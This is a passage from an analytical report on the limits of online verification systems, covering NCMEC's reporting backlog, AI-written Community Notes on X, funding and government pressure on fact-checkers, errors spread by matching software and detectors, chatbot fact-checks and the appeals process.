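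The CyberTipline, run by NCMEC, is closer to a single point of failure than any fact-checker. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn et al., 2024), a Stanford study based on interviews with 66 people, describes NCMEC as having a monopoly both legally and in practice. If NCMEC stopped work, platforms would have no other body to send their reports to under current law.

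The monopoly has advantages. Because NCMEC sees reports from every platform, it can notice when the same email address turns up on two of them. Having one hotline also saves much repeated work. Of the files that companies reported in 2025, 13.9 million of the 29.4 million images and 7.3 million of the 26.3 million videos were unique, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Analysts label a file once, and software recognises it whenever it comes back. One child's images have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years, and several competing hotlines would each have had to examine them.

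NCMEC's backlog is hard to measure. The total number of reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 21.3 million in 2025, but that total is a loose guide to the work involved. Grossman and colleagues point out that a person who tries to upload the same file 60 times can generate 60 reports.

Analysts labelled 14.6 million files in 2025, while companies sent in about 21.2 million unique images and videos. The difference doesn't show how much the backlog grew, because analysts may have labelled some of those files in earlier years and the law stops them from opening others. During the Covid pandemic, staff also began working through every file the hotline has received since 1998, and in early 2024 they expected to need several more years. Grossman and colleagues give no count of unprocessed reports.

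The overload is clearer at the next stage, with the police. A single detective on one of the 61 regional task forces that handle these cases may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year. An estimated 5% to 7.6% of reports to the task forces lead to an arrest. Grossman and colleagues argue that the main problem goes beyond volume, because officers can't tell which reports matter. Two reports, each of a single uploaded image, can look the same, but one may lead nowhere and the other to a child who is being abused at that moment. Officers rely on experience or on names they recognise.

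Overload also makes it harder for an organization to fix the problem. In autumn 2020 developers finished a tool for NCMEC that would match its reports against data from file-sharing networks to help police decide which suspects to investigate first. NCMEC still hadn't connected it when the Stanford study came out in April 2024. NCMEC was short of technical staff, and technology companies often hired away the people it had.

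### Reports involving AI

NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Its annual report for 2025 gives 1.5 million, but more than 1.1 million of those came from Amazon, whose AI division had searched its training data for abuse material. Amazon's reports contained no information about offenders or victims that police could act on. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now puts the 2025 figure at more than 400,000, still about six times the 2024 figure.

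About half of the 400,000 reports don't include enough information to show how anyone used AI. Companies also rarely label AI-generated files, though the reporting form has let them do so since October 2023. Between January 2023 and December 2025 they labeled just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000.

A few senders largely determine the hotline's workload. Just over 300 companies sent reports in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than 75% of the total. A change in one company's software can therefore overload the hotline or ease its workload. Amazon's unusable reports made up about 5% of everything NCMEC received that year. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026, so it can sometimes get a sender to fix the problem.

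### Whether AI checking removes the limit

Software might help with a surge, since it doesn't get tired and can check thousands of items at once. If it could reliably settle 70% of items by itself, the desk in the example would receive only 24 of the 80 that arrive each day in a surge and would never fall behind.

Evidence from X gives this view some support, since helpful notes have become much more common there since AI writers arrived. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted.

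But faster note writing on X sends more work to the raters, because AI writers can propose notes but not rate them. Miller and colleagues call contributors' attention a finite resource, and designed the Community Writer to use it sparingly. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 52% of the visible notes while taking up 22% of the ratings. If every writer needed as few ratings per visible note, the same number of ratings would support about 2.4 times as many visible notes. X could make that gain only once, and any growth after that would need more raters. The real limit is probably lower, because the remaining posts are likely to be harder to agree on.

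X's rules also do little to discourage AI writers from adding to the backlog of notes. The formula that sets each writer's quota leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict. This is fair to writers who tackle obscure posts, but a note nobody rates then uses up only one of the writer's submissions for the day.

A growing backlog of notes could eventually drive volunteers away. Indicator found in 2025 that people whose first note was published were 5% more likely to write another, and that the share of notes X published had fallen from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. It warned that AI notes would compete for the same ratings and make the problem worse. Volunteers had not begun leaving in large numbers by March 2026, but AI's share of visible notes has more than tripled since.

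Automatic detectors have a similar problem. Suppose a platform runs 10,000 genuine videos a day through a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them. That makes 100 false alarms a day, two and a half times what the 40-item desk can clear, without counting any actual fakes. The platform could skip the human check and label whatever the detector flags, but the pressure to do so would be greatest during a crisis, and today's detectors do badly on crisis videos.

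In child protection, automation has already shifted checking work from platforms to investigators. American platforms use software to find much of the material they report, and often no employee opens the file before the report goes out. Federal appeals courts ruled in 2016 and 2021 that NCMEC and the police may not open such files without a warrant. Appeals courts elsewhere have disagreed, but Grossman and colleagues found that NCMEC had stopped checking these files and that many police forces now apply for a warrant to be safe. They would not need to apply if a platform employee had viewed the file first. Officers have since told a court in New Mexico that most of the alerts from Meta's platforms lack essential evidence or are otherwise unusable, and that sorting through them takes time away from real cases, according to Digital Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US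 investigators*.

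## Pressure and capture by funders, platforms and governments

More staff or better software would help an overloaded verifier, but not a captured one, which has started to serve somebody else's interest. Capture can come from a funder, who controls the verifier's income; a platform's owner, who controls the rules for showing verdicts; a government, which controls the law; or an organised group inside a crowd-note system, which controls a block of ratings. Some of these forms of capture are much easier for outsiders to notice than others.

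### What a funder can influence

Funders seldom need to ask for a particular verdict, because they can choose which work to pay for, and fact-checkers who need the money will tend to do more of it. Meta, for example, pays for checks of viral hoaxes on its own apps but not for checks of politicians. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal*, a commentary in the *Weizenbaum Journal*, describes a long debate about whether such arrangements turn fact-checkers into "de facto moderators" who put the platforms' interests first.

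Signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) must disclose their funding, so outsiders can see who pays them. The effect on coverage is much harder to see because it consists of articles they did not write. One test is to compare what an organisation publishes with and without Meta's payment. AFP does well on this test because it checks politicians without that payment, but it is a large news agency. In the IFCN's survey, 74.5% of organisations had budgets under $500,000 in 2025, and organisations that small may not be able to afford much unpaid work.

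Meta also funds the Oversight Board, one of its main critics. Much of what the public knows about the fake Haifa video came from the Board's questions to the company. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that by December 2025 Meta had committed to implementing, or at least exploring, 80% of the Board's 326 recommendations. So the Board has had some influence over its funder, although "exploring" can mean very little. Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board's Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout* mentions reports that Meta has considered ending the funding by 2028. If it did, outsiders would lose one of the few bodies that can get answers from Meta about individual posts.

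### Two readings of Meta's January 2025 decision

In January 2025 Meta cut off funding to its American fact-checkers and decided to stop showing their labels, using its power as both a funder and a platform owner. The change was public, but people still disagree about the reason for it.

Mark Zuckerberg said that the fact-checkers had become politically biased. According to the commentary's summary, he also said that the programme had failed to deal with misinformation, stifled free speech and led to widespread censorship. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that free expression among billions of people is bound to be messy. On this account, the capture happened earlier, when Meta let a profession with a shared political outlook judge what Americans posted. Critics of the Biden administration add that it improperly pushed Meta to remove posts about elections and Covid-19, informal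 pressure known as jawboning. If they are right, Meta was escaping from capture when it ended the programme.

The commentary interprets the decision as a bargain in which Meta gave up the fact-checkers and could hope in return for goodwill from a new government with power over regulation and over the huge American investment in AI. Donald Trump said the change was probably a response to his threats against the company and Zuckerberg. In 2021 Meta had written of the programme, "We know this program is working". A later report to the European Union showed that Meta had demoted 13.9 million posts there because of fact-checkers' ratings and had reversed only 1,849 of those demotions, or about 0.01%. No other category of demoted content had a lower reversal rate.

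None of this proves a bargain. Trump had an obvious reason to claim credit. The European figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because most of those posts were probably copies that software had matched to a much smaller number of verdicts, and reversals usually happen only after someone complains. Meta kept paying fact-checkers abroad, which seems odd if it thought the whole method was broken, but Zuckerberg complained mainly about the American ones. The commentary describes the bargain as one way to view the decision.

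Evidence about what users wanted is mixed. A survey of nearly 1,000 people for The Hill, an American political news outlet, found that 83% of respondents, and 63% of Republicans, supported "false information" labels based on independent fact-checks. But according to research that Nudo and colleagues review, people across the political spectrum generally trust crowd notes more than labels from outside fact-checkers.

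Facebook started its fact-checking programme in 2016, when the public and regulators were alarmed about its role in that year's votes, and the commentary suggests that the company was trying to head off regulation. If so, Meta took on fact-checkers under pressure from one political side and dropped the American ones under pressure from the other. Zuckerberg's account implies that Meta let a biased system run for eight years. Under either account, Meta alone made the decision for every American user of its apps.

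A platform can also change its rules quietly. In Europe, outsiders have some chance of catching this because annual independent audits began when the EU's code on disinformation became part of its Digital Services Act in July 2025. According to Jahangir, platforms have cut the number of measures they commit to under the code by about 31% since 2022. Meta has said it will review its fact-checking commitments in light of changes such as crowd notes, and Google has refused to build fact-checks into Search and YouTube in the way the EU wanted.

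### Whether fact-checkers are biased

Zuckerberg's charge of bias should be considered separately because a biased profession would be a kind of common-cause failure, in which hundreds of organisations could make the same mistakes without sharing a funder or a tool. Bias could enter when fact-checkers choose which claims to check or when they judge them.

The commentary cites a 2013 academic critique by Uscinski and Butler, which faulted fact-checkers for treating selected data as objective and for forcing political speech into true-or-false ratings. Defenders reply that fact-checkers never claimed scientific rigour, and that good fact-checks put a claim back into its context. The commentary also cites research linking conservative views in the United States with a belief that fact-checkers are biased, but that research measures trust and doesn't show whether fact-checkers are biased.

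Counting verdicts doesn't settle whether a fact-checker is biased either. Suppose accounts on the right post 300 false claims in a month, accounts on the left post 200, and a fact-checker picks 10% of each at random. It will publish 30 verdicts against the right and 20 against the left without any bias. Now suppose each side posts 250, and the fact-checker picks 12% of the right's and 8% of the left's. The totals are again 30 and 20. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know which false claims the fact-checker passed over.

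Meta chose crowd notes as a less biased option than professional fact-checkers. Analyses that Nudo and colleagues cite found that notes on X mark Republican posts as misleading significantly more often than Democratic ones, and that neither biased raters nor the mix of users can fully explain the gap. Because these notes require agreement between the two sides, a similar imbalance among professional fact-checkers doesn't prove that they are biased. They could still have a bias on top of a real difference in how often each party's posts are misleading.

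*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites early research which found that crowds can be about as accurate as professional fact-checkers. This is fairly reassuring. Volunteers and professionals come to the work by very different routes, so a strong partisan slant in the professionals' verdicts should have produced a larger gap. But comparing verdicts can't show whether the professionals chose the right claims to check.

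The accusation of bias is hardest to rebut on the choice of what to check. Meta is partly responsible for that choice in its own programme, because its software fills the queue that fact-checkers choose from. Researchers have no public record of fact-checkers' choices to test for slant, and Zuckerberg didn't release one to support the accusation.

### Pressure from governments

Governments can make fact-checking expensive or dangerous. In the IFCN survey, 29.2% of the 137 organisations that answered said they had faced pressure, restrictions or interference from government authorities in 2025. The question was new, so there is no earlier figure to compare. The share of organisations facing legal action over their journalism rose from 16.4% in 2024 to 20.4% in 2025, though the survey doesn't separate suits by officials from suits by companies or private people.

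These numbers measure pressure, not capture. An organisation that reports interference is still independent enough to complain, and one that had given in would have little reason to mention it, so the true extent of capture could be larger or smaller than 29.2%. Only 11.7% of fact-checkers listed legal or regulatory obstacles among their three biggest challenges, compared with 89.1% for funding.

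The United States can use its visa policy to put pressure on fact-checkers from many countries. In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions for foreigners it considered complicit in censoring Americans. According to Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban 'Censors' From Entering The US* (2026), consular officers were told in a December cable to "thoroughly explore" applicants' work histories, social media profiles and media appearances. The government also extended the policy to lawful permanent residents, who could now face deportation, and took action against the leaders of two research organisations. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, warned others in the field to "reverse course".

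The government defended the policy as necessary to protect Americans' speech from coercion by foreign officials. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of researchers and journalists, sued in March 2026. Its lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, say the policy covers researchers, advocates, fact-checkers and people who do safety work for platforms.

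On 14 July 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington suspended the policy while the case continues, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026). He accepted that the government may have a legitimate interest in excluding foreign officials who censor Americans, but found that the policy probably violated the First Amendment because it reached much further and penalised only people who favoured more moderation. Non-citizens could fear for their immigration status "simply because they work in content moderation", according to the ruling, which Raymond quoted for Reuters. On 4 November the court confirmed that the suspension also covers a disputed paragraph, according to the docket in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research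 v. Rubio*. The court has not yet issued a final judgment.

Most of what outsiders know about the policy's effects came from the lawsuit. Without it, they would have seen only that some people had become quieter. One member of the coalition, whom the court calls Member A, skipped its 2025 summit in Berlin for fear of being refused re-entry to the United States, and now helps with its advocacy only behind the scenes. Emma Briant, a British academic at the University of Notre Dame, told the court she was censoring her writing and weighing even domestic speaking invitations against the risk of deportation.

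### Governments that do the checking themselves

In April 2023 India's government amended its internet rules to let it set up a fact-check unit to identify "fake, false or misleading" information about its own business. A platform that ignored the unit's flags would risk losing safe harbour, its legal immunity for what users post, according to the Free Press Journal's *SC To Examine Centre's Appeal*. A government with this power would judge claims about itself and also control whether they stayed online.

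Kunal Kamra, a comedian and political satirist, challenged the rules in the Bombay High Court four days later (Supreme Court Observer, *Challenge to the IT Rules 2023*). In September 2024 the court struck them down, finding that they restricted speech beyond what India's constitution allows.

The government appealed, and the case reached the Supreme Court on 10 March 2026. Kamra and the Editors Guild, a journalists' body, asked who would decide what was fake. The Wire's *Apex Court Urges Balance* reports that the government answered "when we see it, we know it is fake", but also said it did not want to curb satire or criticism. The judges agreed to hear the appeal but refused to suspend the Bombay ruling in the meantime, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023*. Moneylife's *Fact Check Unit Row* (2026) reports that the Association of Indian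 Magazines, another challenger, takes this to mean that the government can't operate the unit while the appeal is pending.

India's government still publishes fact-checks, but it cannot make platforms act on them. *ECI's Sep 26 SIR press note never taken down from website* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the fact-checking service of the government's Press Information Bureau said the Election Commission had never removed a certain press note from its website. The verdict may well be right, but one arm of the state was clearing another while the Supreme Court was considering a case about the chief election commissioner's powers, so readers had good reason to want a second opinion.

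The government can also order platforms to remove posts, and four court cases challenge these powers, including its takedown portal, Sahyog. In August 2026 the Supreme Court halted the challenges pending in two high courts, according to the Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026). The government had asked to move the cases to the Supreme Court, arguing that they rely heavily on the Bombay ruling, according to The Tech Trace's *SC stays challenges to Section 79(3)(b) content takedown regime*. One court may therefore decide the fate of both the fact-check unit and the takedown system.

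Such takedown orders are much harder for outsiders to notice than fact-checks, which must be public to have any effect. Indian rules don't require anyone to tell users about a takedown order, according to the Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). A high court has since held that natural justice requires notifying affected users.

Russia imitates fact-checkers through its state-backed Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name is easily confused with that of the International Fact-Checking Network. The *Weizenbaum Journal* commentary treats it as an example of cynical fact-checking, in which a government borrows the form of fact-checking to spread propaganda and discredit its critics. In November 2024, the European Digital Media Observatory, a research network that tracks disinformation, called it a plan to undermine fact-checking. A reader who sees two "fact-checks" with opposite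 verdicts may well give up on both, so an imitator can do harm without silencing real fact-checkers. Outsiders can best identify an imitator by its record, especially whether it ever rules against the state behind it.

Accreditation gives some protection against government-affiliated bodies. The 2025 IFCN survey let respondents describe themselves as "government-affiliated" for the first time, and none of the 141 did.

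### Organised groups of raters

An organised group can capture a crowd-note system by joining it, without needing a contract or a law. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights warned in March 2025 that "forces that do not respect human rights" could capture crowd notes, and Irene Khan, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, raised a similar concern that September, according to Just Security. The same danger prompted part of the Oversight Board's advice on which countries to leave out.

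Truong and colleagues ran X's published Community Notes code on simulated data, with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters whose ratings they tuned to resemble the real mix. Even when all the raters were honest, the software left unpublished more than 40% of the notes that deserved to appear, in every condition. When the researchers added raters who set out to hide good notes, a minority of 5% to 20% could suppress the accurate notes they targeted. In the worst cases, no genuinely helpful note appeared.

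The agreement rule therefore protects much better against one side's majority than against determined sabotage. But this result comes from a simulation whose honest raters behave as the software's designers assumed people would. On X, five per cent of the 1.3 million people who have rated notes would be 65,000 accounts, each at least six months old and with a verified phone number. That would be a large operation, though a government could afford it, and the crowd in a small country would be far easier to overwhelm.

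Infiltration may be the hardest kind of capture to notice. Most notes never appear, and when one doesn't, outsiders can't tell from the result whether saboteurs voted it down or ordinary raters disagreed. Truong and colleagues mention reports of politically motivated down-rating on X. Researchers can look for groups of saboteurs in X's public ratings, but neither Meta nor TikTok, which has a similar scheme called Footnotes, gave them the data or algorithm needed to do the same.

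### Whether concentration makes capture cheaper

Whether one large verifier is easier to capture than several small ones depends on what the captor wants and on how independent the small ones really are. With a single verifier, a captor has only one set of people to win over, but a large institution also has the resources to resist.

Many independent fact-checkers are harder to silence than one large one, but many that depend on the same funder can be easier to silence. Suppose a government wants to keep a true story from being confirmed. One large fact-checker, with lawyers and financial reserves, has a 10% chance of giving in, while ten small ones each have a 50% chance. If the small ones decide independently, the chance that all ten give in is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, roughly a hundredth of the large one's. If they share a funder, and the government has a 20% chance of getting that funder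 to drop them, the chance that all ten are silenced rises to just over 20%, twice that of the large one. These figures are invented, but the ranking isn't sensitive to the exact numbers.

The result reverses if the captor wants a false label instead. It needs only one fact-checker whose verdicts the platform accepts, and ten small ones give it ten chances. Requiring several to agree would reduce this risk but make it easier to prevent a label the captor doesn't want.

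Small fact-checkers look like easy targets. In the IFCN survey, 36.9% of organisations had budgets of $100,000 or less, so a lawsuit that cost $100,000 to defend would use up at least a year's budget. Organisations in the same country share its courts and laws, whoever funds them. The best protection against pressure from their government is probably a fact-checker in another country, since most governments have little power abroad. The United States is an exception because it can threaten foreigners who want to travel there, and because American companies own many of the platforms.

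Size protects an organisation better against lawsuits than against governments. Meta is much richer than any fact-checker, but it also has far more for a government to threaten, including its AI plans and its treatment by regulators. If the critics are right about January 2025, Meta, the largest institution in the system, gave in because it had so many other interests. A fact-checking charity with Meta's lawyers and none of its other businesses might have resisted.

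Small organisations can also share legal defence and remain free to reach their own verdicts. The IFCN runs a legal defence fund, and in the visa case, researchers who were afraid to give their names took part through a coalition with specialist lawyers.

Shared bodies can also become targets. The IFCN is one of two bodies that control entry to Meta's programme, so anyone who captured it could admit impostors and expel critics in dozens of countries at once.

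## How one wrong verdict spreads

Even independent verifiers with enough time make mistakes. The harm depends on how far the wrong verdict spreads. Platforms apply it to copies of the post, note-writers and chatbots use it as evidence, and people share screenshots that stay online after the verifier corrects it.

### One article, 140 labels

A wrong verdict spreads mostly through Meta's matching software, which applies one fact-check to many posts. In the second half of 2025, Meta used just over 120,000 fact-checking articles to label more than 17 million Facebook posts in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, according to its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for that period. That is about 140 posts per article. A year earlier, the ratio was about 180 for the EU, based on figures in Meta's *Report March 2025* (2025).

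The average article also led to labels in about seven countries, since the numbers of articles that Meta used in each of the 30 countries add up to about 860,000. Meta's 29 or so partners in the region could hardly have written all the articles, because each would have needed to publish more than 20 a day. Many probably came from partners elsewhere, although a footnote in the report describes them as created in the region.

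Suppose one article in 200 is wrong, a rate invented for this example. Then 120,000 articles would include 600 wrong ones, which at 140 posts each would put wrong labels on 84,000 posts. In practice the damage would be uneven, because a verdict can cover thousands of copies of a popular clip but may cover none of an obscure one.

A wrong label matters because people act on it. Users who tried to share a labelled Facebook post gave up about half the time, with rates from 29% in Romania to 62% in Portugal. Some would have changed their minds anyway, and the figures have no comparison group. Meta has also said that 95% of people don't click through a labelled post, a claim repeated in the European Digital Media Observatory's *Top ten disinformation stories in the EU*. The label stays on the post when it is shared in Messenger. Accounts that repeatedly share near-identical copies of posts rated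 False or Altered risk the same penalties as accounts that share the originals.

Tying every copy to one article also makes mistakes easier to undo, since correcting one rating should remove all the labels that depend on it, but someone has to make the correction. In 2022 the Oversight Board examined a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a Meta reviewer had wrongly added to a bank of forbidden images, which matching software used to find and remove copies. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case, and the software kept removing it.

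Several companies share a bank of this kind through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Members add digital fingerprints of terrorist material, and others can search their own platforms for matches. Each company decides what to do with a match, which limits the damage from a bad entry. But outsiders can't inspect the database, so a mistake there would be much harder for them to spot than one in a published fact-check.

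### The BMJ and "partly false information"

An error can also occur after the fact-checker has finished. On 2 November 2021 *The BMJ*, a British medical journal, published an investigation into poor research practices at Ventavia, a contractor on the trial of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. Eight days later Lead Stories, an American fact-checker in Facebook's programme, published a fact-check of the article.

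People who tried to share the investigation then saw a notice that it was "missing context", according to *Viral Suppression*, an account of the dispute. Administrators of Facebook groups where members had shared it got a harsher message about "partly false information in your group". Those are two different ratings on Meta's scale. Alan Duke, the editor-in-chief of Lead Stories, explained that Facebook had created "Missing context" for material that was true but could mislead without more information.

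On 17 December, *The BMJ*'s *Editors ask Mark Zuckerberg to correct errors* called the fact-check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible" and urged Facebook to correct it. The next day, Dean Miller's *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter* (2021) argued that the journal's headline oversold the whistleblower, and that anti-vaccine activists were using the article as proof that the whole trial was fraudulent. In January 2022, a second article in *The BMJ* accused Facebook and Lead Stories of censorship. Lead Stories defended its work again in *Context Matters* (2022).

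Lead Stories had a reasonable point about how activists were using the article, but its remedy fell on the publisher, whose reporting it had not shown to be false. The message to the groups is much harder to defend. Meta's software sent it, and the same kind of software serves every partner in the programme, so a fact-checker cannot prevent such messages by choosing its words carefully. The article drew more than 3.5 million hits, so a small difference in wording reached a very large number of people.

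### Why most alarms can be false

Fact-checkers start from posts that already look suspicious, whereas a platform that runs a detector over everything users upload is checking material that is nearly all genuine.

Take a million items, of which 1% are fake, and a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. It catches 9,000 of the 10,000 fakes. It also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine items. That makes 58,500 alarms, of which only 9,000, or about 15%, are fakes. In general, if p is the share of items that are fake, d the share of fakes that the detector catches and f its false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

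p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The table changes one thing at a time from that starting point.

| Case | Items flagged | Share of flagged items that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 58,500 | 15% |
| The detector catches every fake | 59,500 | 17% |
| It wrongly flags only 0.5% of genuine items | 13,950 | 65% |
| Two independent detectors must agree | 10,575 | 77% |
| Half of the items are fake | 475,000 | 95% |

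Cutting false positives helps a great deal, while catching more fakes hardly helps. The last row is closer to the situation of a fact-checker who runs the tool on a few clips that already look wrong. The same detector result is therefore strong evidence in a newsroom and weak evidence on a platform's upload queue. The row with two detectors assumes that they make unrelated mistakes on genuine items, which the limited evidence on false alarms roughly supports.

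If a platform skipped the human check and sent every flagged item to its matching software, the mistakes would multiply again. At Meta's ratio of 140 posts per verdict, 49,500 wrongly flagged items could lead to about 7 million wrong labels.

Individual false alarms can also do damage, especially in a war. In October 2023 the Israeli government published a photograph of the burned body of a child killed in the Hamas attack. People ran the photograph through AI or Not, a commercial detector, and shared screenshots of its verdict that the image was AI-generated. Hany Farid, a forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the photograph and found no sign that it was. The screenshots helped people who wanted to deny the killing more than their own arguments did, because the verdict seemed to come from a neutral machine.

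Professional training gives only partial protection. *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), a guide in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes an experiment at the University of Mississippi in which journalists used detectors to check suspect videos. Some relied on the tools too heavily, particularly when the result matched their first instinct or their other checks were inconclusive. Those are the situations in which they are least likely to question a false positive. The guide adds that tools often report a percentage, such as "30 percent artificial", which doesn't show whether someone invented the scene or merely corrected the colours.

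### A draft note that reached a senator

A crowd note needs approval from people who usually disagree, which guards against single errors. In October 2025, a false claim bypassed that requirement.

The American news channel MSNBC posted a clip of a large crowd in Boston at one of the "No Kings" protests against President Trump. Zesty Walnut Grackle, an AI writer that is among the most prolific contributors to X's Community Notes, proposed a note saying the video was from 2017. Only some X users could see the draft, and the system never published it. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), screenshots spread anyway, Senator Ted Cruz posted based on them, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, and the BBC confirmed that the footage was new. Cruz's post later disappeared, and the bot acknowledged its error with a screenshot of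 its note.

The agreement rule worked as designed, but it governs only what appears under the post. A screenshot of a draft looks much like a published note to anyone who doesn't know the programme well. Sofia Rubinson, an editor at NewsGuard, could not remember another case of a false claim spreading from a note that raters were still judging.

The rule did stop other errors that CJR found. One AI writer drafted a note that assumed Trump's presidency had ended in 2021, and raters kept it from appearing. Human raters therefore add protection, but they would add less if the source a note cites were wrong, because a rater who follows the link would find apparent confirmation. Notes sometimes rely on professional fact-checks, so a mistaken fact-check can appear on Facebook as a label, on X as a note and in a chatbot's answer. A reader could easily take these for three separate confirmations.

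### Asking Grok

Many X users now skip the notes and ask a chatbot. According to Indicator, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted 447,083 posts between March and September 2025 that tagged Grok to ask whether another post was true. Including other wordings and requests to Perplexity, a rival AI tool, they estimate almost 1.4 million fact-check requests, though some were jokes. That is about three times the number of notes Purnell counted on X over the following seven months.

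Grok quickly answers questions about almost any post, including the many that never get a note. But in a small sample studied by the same researchers, replies from Grok and Perplexity on X matched professional fact-checkers' verdicts somewhat less often than the fact-checkers matched one another. Fact-checkers also disagree, so a mismatch isn't always an error, but the comparison gives no reason to treat one reply as a settled verdict.

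In August 2025, users asked Grok about an AFP photograph of a starving girl in Gaza, and the chatbot wrongly replied that it showed a child in Yemen in 2018. A French member of parliament who had shared the photograph then faced accusations of spreading disinformation, despite having told the truth. As with the Boston protest, the mistake was to assign genuine material to an older event. A detector would not have helped, because the photograph was real and the dispute was about when and where it was taken.

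There is some evidence that people use Grok in place of crowd notes. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's arrival on X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. Requests for notes, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below that projection in the next three months. Three months is a short period for estimating a trend, and the effects of anything else that changed on X at the same time would also be attributed to Grok. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial drop in proposed notes. They suspect that chatbots substitute for notes more than they complement them, but say their data don't establish the cause.

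The two are now partly joined, because the Community Writer, which is built on Grok, also takes up posts that users ask the chatbot about. This should recover some of the lost requests, but it also means that one family of models can produce both the reply and the note. Human raters must approve the note, but the reply appears immediately without their review.

### The liar's dividend

A genuine recording can embarrass someone only if people believe it. Law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that convincing fakes give to people who dismiss real evidence as fake. This advantage grows as the public learns what AI can do.

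The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals, and some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story false or a deepfake. That response raised support for the politician among both supporters and opponents, and raised it more than an apology or silence did. It worked against written reports of a scandal but mostly failed against video.

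The result for video is reassuring, but it comes from a time when few people had seen a convincing AI-generated clip. The survey participants also read a single made-up denial, whereas people may follow a real scandal for weeks while journalists and opponents dispute the denials. The experiments are good evidence that false denials can work, but weaker evidence of how well they work now.

A verifier's known mistakes make a false denial easier to believe. Suppose a politician wants to dismiss a genuine video as fake, and commercial detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine files, independently of one another. The politician's staff can run the video through several detectors and publish only a result that flags it. With five detectors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 14, it is just over half. Having more detectors helps an honest checker who reads all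 the results, but it also makes it easier for a liar to find a false alarm to publish.

Even if every detector classifies the video as real, the politician can cite an earlier false alarm, such as the one about the photograph from Israel, to argue that the tools are unreliable. The argument is weak, because labeling some real pictures as fake does not make a tool more likely to label a fake as real. But it is hard to rebut in a sentence, and detectors do also miss many fakes.

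Some denials are true. In January 2024 a recording spread in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal denied making them and received death threats. Police called on two forensics experts and consultants from the FBI, and by late April the authorities had announced that a disgruntled employee had made the recording with a voice-cloning tool. Dismissing every denial would be unjust to people in the principal's position, but accepting them all would reward the guilty. The public needs verdicts it trusts to tell true denials from false ones, so a wrong verdict that weakens this trust does harm beyond the item it concerns.

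### Appeals

People who think a verdict is wrong have very different chances of changing it, depending on who made it.

When a Facebook or Instagram user disputes a fact-checker's rating, the dispute goes to that same fact-checker, which already has the evidence but would have to admit its own mistake. EFCSN (2025), the European fact-checkers' network, describes the work as journalism with a right to editorial discretion. That is a good reason for Meta not to overrule verdicts, but it means that no one independent reviews the complaint within the programme.

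There is more data on Meta's own decisions in Europe. The table covers July to December 2025. Removals are for harmful health misinformation, interference with voting or a census, and inauthentic behaviour. Demotions are for "likely misinformation", which probably overlaps with fact-checkers' ratings.

| Meta's decision | Posts affected | Appealed | Restored | Median wait in most countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
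| Facebook removals | Over 3.4 million | Over 3,000 | 2,081 | Under 10 minutes |
| Instagram removals | Over 160,000 | Over 9,300 | 8,744 | Under 2 hours |
| Facebook demotions | Over 7.2 million | Over 120,000 | 11,823 | About 130 hours |
| Instagram demotions | Over 38,000 | Over 2,900 | 275 | About 140 hours |

Meta usually settles an appeal against removal within minutes or hours, and most people who appeal get the post back. Appeals against demotion take more than five days in most countries and succeed about one time in ten. The median wait on Facebook was far longer in some of the largest countries, at about 28 days in Germany, 56 in Spain and 65 in Italy, which together accounted for nearly half of all appeals against demotion. If Facebook posts stop drawing views roughly as fast as posts on X do, a decision after five days comes too late to restore much of the audience.

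The number of restored posts understates the number of mistakes. Users appealed fewer than 2% of Facebook's demotions. If the other demotions were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Meta would have wrongly demoted about 700,000 posts instead of 11,823. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the true number is probably well below 700,000.

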